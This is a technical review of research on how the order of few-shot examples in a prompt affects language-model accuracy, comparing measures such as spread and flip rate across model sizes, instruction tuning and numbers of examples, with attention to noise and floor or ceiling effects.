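# Does sensitivity to the order of examples in a prompt shrink with larger models, instruction tuning and more examples?

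## What order sensitivity is and how it is measured

Order sensitivity is how much a language model's answers, or its accuracy, change when someone rearranges the worked examples in its prompt. A language model is a program that continues text, and the prompt is the text it continues. If the prompt contains a few questions with their answers and then a question without one, the most likely continuation is an answer of the same kind. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model performs the task using only the examples, with no change to its parameters, the numerical weights set during training. Each example is an input with its answer and is called a "shot", so an 8-shot prompt contains eight examples.

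Here is a small prompt for sorting film reviews into positive and negative, with its two examples in both possible orders.

| | One order | The other order |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Review: a dull, lazy sequel. Answer: Negative | Review: a modest film that earns its ending. Answer: Positive |
| Example 2 | Review: a modest film that earns its ending. Answer: Positive | Review: a dull, lazy sequel. Answer: Negative |
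| Question | Review: I laughed all the way home. Answer: | Review: I laughed all the way home. Answer: |

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tested such a pair on a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The model labelled 88.5% of the test reviews correctly with the negative review first, but only 51.3%, barely better than chance, with the positive review first. They chose the pair as an illustration, so the difference is larger than average.

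### Why the order could matter

Most language models process text from left to right, so their processing of each example can draw on earlier examples but not later ones. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, measured how much difference this makes. They moved the first of ten examples step by step towards the back and compared the model's internal representation of the same text at each position. In Llama-2-chat-7B, a left-to-right model from Meta, the similarity between positions fell as low as 0.553, where 1 means identical. In Flan-T5-XL, a Google model that processes the whole input in both directions, it typically stayed above 0.90.

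The answers showed a similar difference. Xiang and colleagues tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and professional subjects, asking each question under 20 random orders of ten examples. Among the questions that a majority vote over the 20 orders got right, the share that at least one order got wrong was 19.5% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama model and 11.1% for Flan-T5-XXL, although the two had almost the same majority-vote accuracy (53.2% and 53.0%). The models also differ in their training, so the result is consistent with the left-to-right explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of reading direction. Order still affected Flan-T5-XXL, which takes in the whole prompt at once but still registers each word's position.

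Zhao and colleagues found that order can affect answers through what they called recency bias, the tendency to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then one negative, GPT-3 2.7B answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. In a fact-recall task with four examples, the model repeated the first and second answers each about 8 percentage points more often than was correct, the third 14.3 points more often, and the fourth 16.1 points more often.

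For most tasks, the order of the examples should not affect the answer. A set of labelled reviews, for instance, illustrates the same task in any order. If g(S, x) is the answer to question x after the examples S, then a learner that treats S as an unordered set satisfies g(π(S), x) = g(S, x) for every reordering π. *Scaling In-Context Demonstrations with Structured Attention* (2023) lists this property among the design goals for an ideal in-context learner, partly because people would not have to search for a good order. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) gives a proof that one specially built architecture has it. Ordinary large language models do not, as *In-Context Learning for Few-Shot Molecular Property Prediction* (2023) points out.

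### The claims and the measures

This report examines whether order sensitivity shrinks with more model parameters, with instruction tuning (further training on instructions paired with good responses), and with more examples in the prompt. The answer in each case can depend on how sensitivity is measured.

Suppose an experimenter draws M different sets of examples, puts each set into P different orders, and runs every resulting prompt on the same N test questions. Write a(i, j) for the accuracy with set i in order j. The order spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across the orders of one fixed set, averaged over the sets:

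order spread = (1/M) × Σᵢ std( a(i,1), a(i,2), …, a(i,P) )

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used M = 10, P = 10 and N = 500, or a hundred prompts for each model and task. A spread of 0.02 means that accuracy typically differs from its average by two percentage points when only the order changes. Some published deviations look similar but measure something else. For instance, the main results table in Zhao and colleagues gives the deviation across different sets of examples, which mixes the effect of the choice of examples with the effect of their order.

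The best-to-worst gap is the distance between the luckiest and the unluckiest order of one set:

gap(i) = maxⱼ a(i, j) − minⱼ a(i, j)

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3 2.7B on film reviews with four examples in all 24 possible orders, and its accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%, a gap of 39.1 points between the best and worst order. But the expected gap grows with the number of orders tried, even for the same model. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the expected gap is about 3.1 standard deviations with ten orders and 3.9 with 24. Ten examples can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, so with more than a handful of examples it is impractical to try them all, and the reported gap depends on how many were tried.

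The flip rate goes down to the single question. It is the share of test questions whose answer changes when the examples change places:

flip rate = (1/N) × Σ (share of pairs of orders that give question q different answers), summed over the N questions q

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, measured order sensitivity as the percentage of predictions that a random reshuffle changed, averaged over three reshuffles. Other researchers count a question as flipped if any of several orders changes its answer. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) do this over six orders in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, which reorders answer options, text passages and images. They warn that the figure can only rise as orders are added. For example, if a model gets a question with two possible answers right under 90% of orders, two random orders disagree 18% of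 the time, six orders contain at least one disagreement 47% of the time, and twenty orders do so 88% of the time. Flip rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both compared the same number of orders.

On questions with more than two possible answers, reordering the examples can change a model's answer from one wrong option to another without changing its score. The rate at which correctness flips is therefore never higher than the rate at which answers flip.

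### From flips to spread

The order spread is mathematically linked to the flip rate of correctness. Let p be the chance that the model gets a given test question right under a randomly drawn order. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, the variance of the question's score is p(1 − p). The question's flip rate is the chance that the model gets it right under one of two independently drawn orders and wrong under the other, which is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p). The variance of the score is therefore half the flip rate.

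Accuracy is the average score over N questions. If the questions flip independently of one another, their variances add up, and averaging divides the sum by N². With f for the average rate at which correctness flips:

variance of accuracy = (1/N²) × (N × f/2) = f/(2N)

The order spread is the square root of this, so f = 2N × spread². With the 500 questions that Li and colleagues used, f is 1,000 times the squared spread. The 7-billion-parameter model they tested from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family had a spread of 0.0119, averaged over seven tasks, which corresponds to a believable 14% or so of questions flipping between two random orders. The half-billion-parameter model of the same family had a spread of 0.0223, which would need about 50% of questions to flip.

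The flip rate, 2p(1 − p), can be at most 50%, which it reaches when p is one half. Independent flips could explain the smaller model's spread only if the order of the examples decided every test question like a coin toss. On one of the seven tasks, sorting news items into four topics, its spread was 0.0458, which would require a flip rate of 210%. The flips therefore can't be independent, and many questions must be turning right or wrong together.

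It takes surprisingly little togetherness. If every pair of questions has the same correlation ρ, and every question the same variance, the variance of accuracy becomes

f/(2N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 500 questions and a flip rate of 30%, a correlation of 0.012 is enough to produce the spread of 0.0458. Recency bias would produce this correlation, since a prompt that ends on a run of one label pushes many answers towards that label at once. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, where the model assigned labels very unevenly under most of the orders that performed badly.

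The spread in accuracy can also be small when many answers change. If a test is half positive and half negative reviews, a model that answers "Positive" to everything under one order and "Negative" to everything under another scores 50% both times. The spread across those two orders is zero, yet every answer has changed. Real cases are less extreme. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reports one from a related problem, the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. When a Llama model reasoned before answering, its flip rate barely changed (54.7% to 53.3%), while a measure of how unevenly it treated the option positions fell from 5.56 to 0.81.

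By the same formula, a model's spread shrinks as the test gets longer. If answers flip independently across questions, a flip rate of 14% gives a spread of 1.2 points on 500 questions and under 0.4 points on 5,000. Spreads from tests of different lengths therefore cannot be compared directly.

### How a measurement can mislead

A model that can't do a task can still look insensitive to example order because its accuracy stays near chance, which is called a floor effect. Lu and colleagues tested models on classifying sentences as subjective or objective, where always choosing one label scores 50.0%. The smallest, a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters, averaged 52.1% with a standard deviation of 0.7, while GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3. The small model's deviation was about a tenth as large because it was guessing. Lu and colleagues describe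 these as deviations over different example sets, each run in many orders, so the figures may not reflect the effect of order alone.

Scores also vary less between orders when a model is nearly always right. On film reviews the 175-billion-parameter model averaged 93.9% with a deviation of 0.6. If average accuracy is A, the correctness flip rate between two random orders cannot exceed 2A(1 − A), which is 50% for a model that is right half the time and about 11% for one at 93.9%. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) makes the same point about run-to-run variation, noting that scores near 25% on four-way questions will appear to vary less than scores near 50%, whatever the model's real stability. Someone who only wants film reviews sorted does get steadier answers from the better model, but this is weak evidence of how that model would behave on questions it finds hard. Since larger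 models usually score higher, a test that is too easy will tend to favour the claim that order sensitivity shrinks with size.

A model's answers can also change for reasons unrelated to the order of the examples. Many systems choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely next word, so identical prompts should give identical answers, but often they don't. *Exact on Paper* (2026) sent the same prompts to the same model and rearranged only the sequence of requests to the server. Correctness changed on 1.3–1.6% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on about 6% of a harder set of 500 mathematics problems. The changes disappeared with numerical routines whose results do not depend on which requests the server handles together. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found a similar level for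 AI models that judge other models' answers, where two identical runs at temperature 0 disagreed on about 5% of verdicts. The figure can be far higher for systems that also operate software tools. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), GPT-5.1 with such tools got 59% of 200 questions right in some runs and wrong in others over four identical runs, although its overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 4.1 points.

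The remedy is a same-order repeat. The experimenter runs the identical prompt again, as many times as there are reordered prompts, and computes the same measure on the repeats. Paruchuri and colleagues then subtract one flip rate from the other:

excess due to order = flip rate across orders − flip rate across same-order repeats

Paruchuri and colleagues tested two of Google's Gemini models on medical questions with several passages of evidence. The models flipped their answers on 20% and 21% of questions when the passages were reordered, but also on 11% and 15% when the prompt was unchanged, so more than half of the apparent order effect was noise. Paruchuri and colleagues treat the difference between the two rates as only an estimate of the order effect, and this difference can be negative. When order sensitivity is measured as a spread, the variances should be subtracted instead, because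 independent sources of variation add as variances. For example, a spread of 2.0 points across orders and 1.2 points with the order fixed leaves √(2.0² − 1.2²) = 1.6 points.

Reordering and plain repetition also have to be compared over the same number of calls. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which studies the order of answer options, compares two calls with the same order to two calls with different orders. For two of three commercial models, reordering changed answers about as often as plain repetition did. Li and colleagues don't report repeated calls with the same order, so it is unclear how much of their spreads is noise.

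How the orders are chosen affects what an experiment can find. Random shuffles measure what a user who ignores order should expect, while designed orders, such as all the positive examples followed by all the negative ones, test how bad results can get. With two positive and two negative examples, two of the six possible label patterns are fully sorted, so a third of random shuffles produce a sorted prompt. With ten of each, there are 184,756 patterns and the chance of a sorted one drops to about 1 in 92,000. Random shuffles of long prompts therefore almost never include the orders most likely to do harm, and if the flip rate falls as examples are added, this may be part of the reason. Bertsch and colleagues tried both methods and found that as prompts grew, random reshuffling changed fewer predictions but sorting by label lowered accuracy more.

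## Shuffling a few examples in models of different sizes

The most direct way to test whether larger models are less sensitive to order is to shuffle the same few examples in prompts to models of different sizes and compare the results. Researchers first did this in 2021 with GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI models with 0.1 billion to 175 billion parameters. Others ran similar experiments on newer models in 2025.

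### GPT-2 and GPT-3

The range from 54.3% to 93.4% accuracy described earlier comes from a test that Zhao and colleagues ran on ten sets of four film reviews. The test isolates the effect of order, but it covers only one model size, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3.

In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues wrote that "the variance persists with more data and larger models", which people often quote as evidence that scale doesn't eliminate order sensitivity. They based this on a plot of accuracy on three tasks at several model sizes, where the error bars, according to the caption, show the standard deviation across different choices of examples. For these runs they drew five random sets of examples and put each set in a single arbitrary order, without balancing the labels. A wide error bar could come from the choice of examples, an unbalanced mix of labels or the order, so the plot can't show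 whether the effect of order persisted.

Even on this mixed measure, size had no consistent effect. With four examples, the deviation on film reviews fell from 10.2 points in the 2.7-billion-parameter model to 3.3 in the 175-billion one. On AG News, a task of sorting news items into four topics, it rose from 8.3 to 10.9. Across eleven tasks it fell in eight and rose in three, although for four of the tasks the larger model had only 13 billion parameters. A standard deviation computed from five values is uncertain by about a third, so single comparisons are weak evidence. With eight examples, the AG News deviation fell from 7.8 in the smaller model to 2.6 in the larger one.

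Lu and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of size. They ran all 24 orders of one set of four examples on four GPT-2 models and on GPT-3 models of up to 175 billion parameters. On film reviews, some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others close to 50%. They concluded that adding parameters reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because order still mattered for classifying sentences as subjective or objective in models with billions of parameters.

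They then extended the test to eleven tasks, using five sets of examples in 24 orders each and 256 questions per task. For the 175-billion-parameter model, their budget allowed only two sets in 12 orders. The deviations they published don't measure the effect of order alone, and the table's caption doesn't make clear how they were calculated from the different orders. If they averaged over the orders first, the deviation leaves out most of the effect of order, but if they pooled all 120 runs, it mixes that effect with the effect of the choice of examples. A deviation of 0.6 points over two sets may mean only that the two averages were about one point apart.

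In the same table, Lu and colleagues also report the average accuracy of the four best orders, which they picked after seeing the scores. The lead of these orders over the average of all orders is a cleaner measure, because the examples are the same and only their order differs. Here is that lead, averaged over the eleven tasks, next to the published deviations.

| Parameters | Film reviews: accuracy (deviation) | Subjective or objective: accuracy (deviation) | Mean deviation, 11 tasks | Mean lead of the four best orders, 11 tasks |
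|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 58.9% (7.8) | 52.1% (0.7) | 5.9 | 11.0 |
| 0.3 billion | 61.0% (13.2) | 54.4% (7.9) | 7.6 | 17.6 |
| 0.8 billion | 74.5% (10.3) | 56.4% (9.1) | 9.0 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.8% (10.8) | 59.7% (10.4) | 7.0 | 12.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 78.0% (10.7) | 49.1% (2.9) | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| 175 billion | 93.9% (0.6) | 71.2% (7.3) | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The last column slightly understates the largest model's sensitivity to order, because that model was tested with 12 orders instead of 24. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best four of 24 orders lie about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best four of 12 about 1.0. The largest model's lead of 3.6 points therefore corresponds to roughly 5 points on the scale of the other rows, which is still only half the lead at 2.7 billion parameters.

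Below that size, neither average declines steadily. Both rise at first, peak at 0.3 or 0.8 billion parameters, and return to near their starting values by 2.7 billion. The 2021 evidence that size helps therefore comes almost entirely from a single 65-fold jump in size, and the larger model was tested with only two sets of examples.

The deviation rose over that jump on three of the eleven tasks. It went from 2.9 to 7.3 points on the subjective/objective task, and from 0.7 to 5.1 on CB and 1.9 to 2.8 on RTE, which both test whether one sentence follows from another. On all three, the 2.7-billion-parameter model did no better than always picking the most common label. Its accuracy was 49.1% against 50.0% for that strategy on the subjective/objective task, 50.4% against 51.8% on CB, and 48.6% against 52.7% on RTE. The rise therefore probably reflects the floor effect described earlier.

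An order that worked well in one model also did not reliably work well in another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% in the 0.8-billion-parameter version. Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy in each model, and the rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation.

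### Recency bias and the size of the swing

The way recency bias acts on a model's answers partly explains why the effect of order first grows and then shrinks as models improve. Zhao and colleagues found that a prompt's biases typically move all of the model's probabilities in one direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave the answer "Positive" a high probability for many negative reviews, so the usual cut-off of 50% produced many mistakes. But it still gave "Positive" a higher probability for positive reviews than for negative ones. A cut-off of 68% would have classified 94% of the reviews correctly using the same probabilities.

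Zhao and colleagues measured this shift by replacing the question with a content-free input, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would answer "Positive" with 50% probability. After a prompt with one negative and then one positive review, GPT-3 answered "Positive" with 61.8% probability. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input, then picks the label with the larger result. Suppose a new review gets 55% for "Positive" and 45% for "Negative". Dividing gives 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18, so the corrected answer is "Negative".

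The correction worked much better in the large model. With four examples, on six classification tasks, the average deviation across example sets was 9.4 points in the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 9.8 in the 175-billion one, so size alone did not reduce it. Calibration lowered these figures to 7.7 and 3.8. Apparently, most of the large model's instability came from a shift towards some labels, which a few extra queries could remove, but most of the small model's did not. These deviations again reflect the choice of examples and the balance of labels as well as the order, so recency bias is only one of the biases that the correction removes.

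Recency bias doesn't fully explain the effect of order either. If it did, the same label patterns, such as two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, would do badly in every model. Lu and colleagues compared the six possible patterns of two positive and two negative examples across models, and the patterns that did well seemed to vary randomly with model size. They also applied the calibration to all two-example prompts on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Accuracy rose a lot but still varied widely between prompts.

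For the part that does act as a shift, a small calculation shows how its effect depends on how good the model is. Suppose that a model gives every review a score and answers "Positive" when the score is above zero. Positive reviews score d on average and negative ones −d, and both scatter around their average in a bell curve with standard deviation 1. A better model has a larger d. Now let an unlucky order add b to every score. If the test has equal numbers of both labels, then

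accuracy = ½ × [Φ(d + b) + Φ(d − b)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. The table uses the same shift, b = 1, for models of increasing quality.

| d | Accuracy without the shift | Accuracy with the shift | Points lost | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 62% | 7 | 31% |
| 1 | 84% | 74% | 10 | 24% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 84% | 9 | 15% |
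| 2 | 98% | 92% | 6 | 8% |

The bias is equally strong in every row, but the loss of accuracy still grows and then shrinks, much like the average deviations of the GPT models. The share of changed answers falls with every row. The spread can therefore fall among the largest models without recency bias weakening, simply because a larger model separates the labels better on that task. On a harder task, the same model's results may resemble those in the middle rows again.

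### Open models from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters

Li and colleagues published the fullest comparison by model size in November 2025, measuring the order spread with the design described earlier. Four of the seven tasks with published spreads involve classifying text: AG News, the topics of *New York Times* articles, the locations of *New York Times* articles, and the categories of encyclopaedia entries (DBPedia). The other three are MMLU (a multiple-choice exam), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (harder mathematics problems). The prompts held 8 examples for the two mathematics tasks and two per label, or between 8 and 28 in total, for the other tasks.

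Li and colleagues put every set of examples in a standard alphabetical order, then applied the same ten random rearrangements to each set. This let them also measure the effect of choosing different examples, by holding the rearrangement fixed and changing the set. Averaged over all models and tasks, the spread was 0.0197 for order and only 14% larger, at 0.0225, for the choice of examples. Most people who write prompts take far more care over which examples to include than over their order.

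Li and colleagues describe larger models as more stable. The table shows their reported mean spread over the seven tasks and a median calculated from their results for each task. It leaves out two models distilled from a reasoning model, both of which had higher spreads than nearly all the others.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Mean order spread | Median order spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 | 0.0223, 0.0134, 0.0129, 0.0119 | 0.0126, 0.0115, 0.0121, 0.0119 |
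| Gemma | 2, 7 | 0.0217, 0.0161 | 0.0192, 0.0150 |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | 0.0204, 0.0115 | 0.0194, 0.0086 |
| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8 | 0.0184, 0.0152, 0.0277 | 0.0172, 0.0142, 0.0107 |
| Gemma-3 | 27 | 0.0157 | 0.0080 |
| GPT-5 nano | not published | 0.0234 | 0.0129 |

The mean spreads give the claim only modest support. Spread falls with size in three of the four families with more than one model, but it rises sharply in the largest Llama model. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 has a higher mean spread than a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Across the twelve open models, the rank correlation between size and mean spread is about −0.36. With that many models, it would have to reach about −0.59 to be significant by the usual test.

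In the Qwen family, most of the fall happens between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the later steps are small. If accuracies follow a bell curve, each of these means has a sampling error of roughly 0.0004, so the step from 0.0134 to 0.0129 could easily be due to chance.

The medians support the claim better, with a rank correlation of about −0.64, because a few tasks went badly wrong in some of the larger models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a spread of 0.0879 on the encyclopaedia task and 0.0428 on article locations. On the other five tasks, the average spread fell with size as expected, from 0.0198 at 1 billion parameters to 0.0161 at 3 billion and 0.0126 at 8 billion. The encyclopaedia result looks like a breakdown. The 8-billion model averaged 32.6% there, compared with 63.9% for the 1-billion model and 77.9% for the 3-billion model, yet the best of 128 random orders raised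 it to 64.3%. Li and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps many orders led the model to answer in a form that the scoring didn't recognise. The three Llama models also come from two different releases, so they differ in more than size.

Gemma-3 has a similar outlier, with a spread of 0.0529 on MMLU and an average of 0.0095 on the other six tasks. These outliers matter in practice, because someone who sorts encyclopaedia entries with the Llama model would get that instability. The larger models in this study were steadier on a typical task, but occasionally one of them was far less steady than a much smaller model.

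GPT-5 nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, can't be used to judge the effect of size because OpenAI doesn't publish its parameter count. Changing the order of the examples moved its accuracy more than changing the examples themselves did. Li and colleagues call it apparently the most sensitive to order, but that is true only of the ratio between these two spreads. Its order spread of 0.0234 is lower than that of the largest Llama model.

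The change in spread with model size also varied by kind of task. In the Qwen2.5, Gemma and Gemma-2 families, the fall in average spread came mostly from classification tasks, above all AG News, where the spread was 0.0530 in the smaller Gemma model and 0.0103 in the larger. Without AG News, the Gemma family's average spread would have risen slightly, from 0.0165 to 0.0170. On both mathematics tasks, the largest model in each of these three families had a slightly higher spread than the smallest. On GSM8K, for instance, Gemma-2's spread rose from 0.0131 to 0.0150. In the Llama family, the spread fell on both mathematics tasks.

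Larger models also gained less from searching for a good order. Li and colleagues tried 128 random orders on 1,000 questions outside the test set, then used the best order on the test. In classifying articles by topic, this raised the smallest Qwen model's score from an average of 26.3% to 36.5%, but the 7-billion-parameter model's only from 62.5% to 64.7%.

### Moving the whole block of examples

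In a related experiment, Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept five examples in the same order but moved them as a block to different parts of the prompt. They tested ten instruction-tuned chat models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. These models receive a system prompt with standing instructions, then a user message with the question. The block went at the start or end of the system prompt, or directly before or after the question in the user message. Each model answered 200 questions on each of eight tasks at temperature 0.

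Moving the whole block of examples tests whether larger models are less affected by the position of the same information. It doesn't test order sensitivity in the strict sense, because the examples stay in the same order. Cobbina and Zhou report that larger models are less affected. On MMLU, moving the block from its default place before the question changed fewer answers as model size increased, although the trend was weak and not uniform.

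| Model | Examples anywhere before the question | Examples after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 50–56% | 38% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 69–71% | 41% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 81–83% | 82% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 57–59% | 23% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 57–59% | 57% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 77–81% | 77% |

The small models did worse when the examples came after the question, an unusual layout that most people would avoid, but the largest ones didn't. When the examples came before the question, their exact position mattered little at any size, and Cobbina and Zhou found no significant difference between the three early positions across all ten models. With 200 questions, a two-point gap is only four answers.

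Two other families fit the pattern less well. Mixtral 8x7B, the larger of the two Mistral models, fell from 56–59% to 12% when the examples came last, a steeper drop than the 7-billion-parameter Mistral's. An 8-billion-parameter Cohere model fell from over 90% to 5%, but its high scores are suspicious, since the similarly sized Qwen and Llama models scored 71% or lower.

Some of the reported gains in stability come from tasks that are poor tests of it. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another, Cobbina and Zhou report that moving the block of examples from the default place to the very start changed over 20% of answers in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and under 10% in the 70-billion one. But all ten models scored between 29% and 36% in every position, about what guessing among three answers would give. The accuracy figures are a safer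 guide than the appendix's figures for changed answers on each task, which show non-zero changes for the default position even though it is supposed to be the baseline.

In summarisation the effect seemed to persist at every model size, with close to 100% of outputs "flipping" when the examples came after the text. Cobbina and Zhou counted a flip whenever a summary's score moved by more than 0.05 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording a summary shares, in the same sequence, with a reference summary. Two equally good summaries can easily differ by that much, so this figure isn't comparable with a flip from "Positive" to "Negative". Average scores on news articles varied less with position in the larger model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.26 in all four positions, while the 3-billion one scored about 0.25 with the examples first and 0.10 with them last.

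On summaries of whole book chapters, however, larger models weren't consistently less sensitive to the position of the examples. The gap between the best and worst positions was 0.032 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.070 for the largest. Results on school arithmetic were even less predictable. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored about 6 for overlap with the reference solution when the examples were in the system prompt and 42 when they came after the question, the reverse of the usual pattern.

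### Where a ceiling could explain the fall

Spread may also fall because the test has become too easy for the larger models, and the GPT-3 results closely fit this explanation. On the six of eleven tasks where the 175-billion-parameter model scored above 80%, the four best orders beat the average order by 1.6 points. On the other five, they beat it by 6.1 points, or about 8.6 after adjusting for having tried only 12 orders. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the gap on those same five tasks was 7.7 points.

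That comparison somewhat understates the benefit of size, because the smaller model was guessing on three of the five tasks and had little accuracy for order to disturb. On the other two tasks, the adjusted lead fell from 7.5 to about 7 points for sorting questions by the type of answer they ask for (TREC), and from 12.7 to about 5 for rating film reviews on a five-step scale (SST-5). Size therefore still helps somewhat when accuracy is not near its ceiling, but much less than the film-review figures of 10.7 and 0.6 suggest.

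A ceiling on accuracy can't explain all of the declines in spread that Li and colleagues found. On article topics, Qwen2.5's spread fell from 0.0449 to 0.0160 while its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 62.5%, closer to the middle of the scale, where scores have the most room to vary. On article locations, the spread fell from 0.0229 to 0.0089 while accuracy hardly moved (38.4% to 44.2%). The larger model was therefore less sensitive to the order of the examples on these two tasks. Li and colleagues don't list accuracies for AG News, which contributes most to the decline in the Gemma families, so a ceiling remains possible there.

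The spreads of the largest models may be almost entirely noise. *Exact on Paper* found noise rates of 1.3% to 6% for identical prompts. At those rates, the formula that links spread to flips gives a spread of 0.004 to 0.008 on 500 questions, even with no reordering. The median spread for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 is 0.0080. Without repeated runs in the same order, nobody can tell how much of that is due to order, and the effect of order could shrink more steeply with size than the published spreads do.

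In these comparisons, models of 7 billion parameters or more are usually less sensitive to a random shuffle than models of 2 billion or fewer on sorting tasks with 8 to 28 examples, and in some cases a ceiling effect can't explain the difference. On mathematics, the larger models are not consistently more stable, and one family's largest model was its least stable on average. Model families also differ in their training data and in whether they were instruction-tuned, so differences between families can't be attributed to size alone.

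## Comparing raw, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained models

A clean test of how instruction tuning affects order sensitivity would compare a base model, trained only to continue text, with its instruction-tuned version. No published study appears to have done this for the order spread, or to have isolated the effect of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model further towards responses that people prefer. The existing evidence is indirect, and some of it comes from models trained specifically to cope with reordered examples.

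### What a clean comparison would need

Both versions of the model should answer the same questions after the same sets of examples in the same orders, with the same decoding method (the rule for picking each next word). Each version also needs its own repeated runs with the order unchanged, because one may be noisier than the other. The questions should be hard for both versions. Tuning usually raises accuracy, and if the tuned version got nearly every question right, it would look steadier because its score would have little room to vary.

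Prompt format is hard to match between base and chat models. Developers train chat models on text with special markers around each message, while base models have mostly seen plain text. If each version gets its usual format, a difference in order sensitivity may come from the format. If both get the same format, it will be unfamiliar to one of them. The safest design runs both versions in both formats. In *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) compared a prompt format they had optimised with three minimal ones, and in many cases order mattered much more with the minimal formats.

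Instruction tuning could plausibly reduce order sensitivity. A base model has to work out the task largely from the examples, while a tuned model can take it from an instruction such as "label each review positive or negative", so the examples should matter less. In the earlier calculation of recency bias, a shift of b = 1 lowered accuracy by 10 points and changed 24% of answers for a model with d = 1. If the instruction halved that shift, the accuracy loss would fall to about 3 points, but the share of changed answers would fall only to 12%.

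But a tuned model still processes text from left to right, because tuning changes its parameters and not its architecture. Two experiments suggest that training can largely compensate for this, at least when it is designed to.

### Training models on prompts with examples

In *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2021) trained models on many different tasks. Each prompt had an instruction, a few examples drawn at random each time and a question, with the correct answer as the target. They then tested the models on new tasks without further training, using two collections. BinaryClfs has 204 yes-or-no classification tasks, of which 73 were for testing, and they kept tasks similar to those 73 out of the training set. LAMA tests factual knowledge by asking for a missing word.

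One analysis splits the variance in a model's scores into parts due to the wording of the instruction, the choice of examples and their order. The part due to order is roughly the square of the order spread.

| Model and test | Order variance, raw | Order variance, tuned | Choice variance, raw | Choice variance, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, LAMA | 1.82 | 0.66 | 3.74 | 1.78 |
| BERT-Large, LAMA | 2.14 | 0.61 | 6.30 | 2.57 |
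| GPT-2 Medium, BinaryClfs | 9.26 | 1.41 | 18.52 | 11.46 |
| GPT-2 Large, BinaryClfs | 8.84 | 1.58 | 20.33 | 11.62 |

Chen and colleagues report that tuning cut order variance sixfold on BinaryClfs and by 68% on LAMA. On BinaryClfs, this means the standard deviation fell from about 3.0 points to 1.2. The variance due to the choice of examples fell much less. In GPT-2 Medium, order variance was half the choice variance before tuning and an eighth of it afterwards.

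A floor or ceiling effect doesn't explain the improvement. On BinaryClfs, where guessing scores 50, the raw models scored about 58 and the tuned ones 67 to 70, so the tuned models had more room to vary and still varied less. But the score is AUC-ROC, the chance that the model rates a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, and it doesn't change if every rating shifts by the same amount. The BinaryClfs figures therefore miss any order effect that only shifts all ratings equally towards one label, which is how recency bias often works.

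This training also differs from ordinary instruction tuning, which doesn't always include prompts with examples. If a model is never trained on such prompts, nothing in its training directly teaches it that the order of examples is irrelevant. Chen and colleagues used a separate instruction-tuning baseline, trained on an instruction and a question with no examples in the prompt. They conjecture that their own models became less sensitive to order because they were trained on many orders. Those models had fewer than a billion parameters and were given at most five examples.

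Xiang and colleagues trained chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters directly for consistency across example orders. They showed a model the same question after the same ten examples in eight orders, and adjusted a small set of added parameters with two goals. The first was to make the internal representation of an early example resemble the one it has at the end of the list, where the model has already read all the others. The second was to make the model's final state, from which it produces the answer, similar across the eight orders. The training did not need correct answers to the questions.

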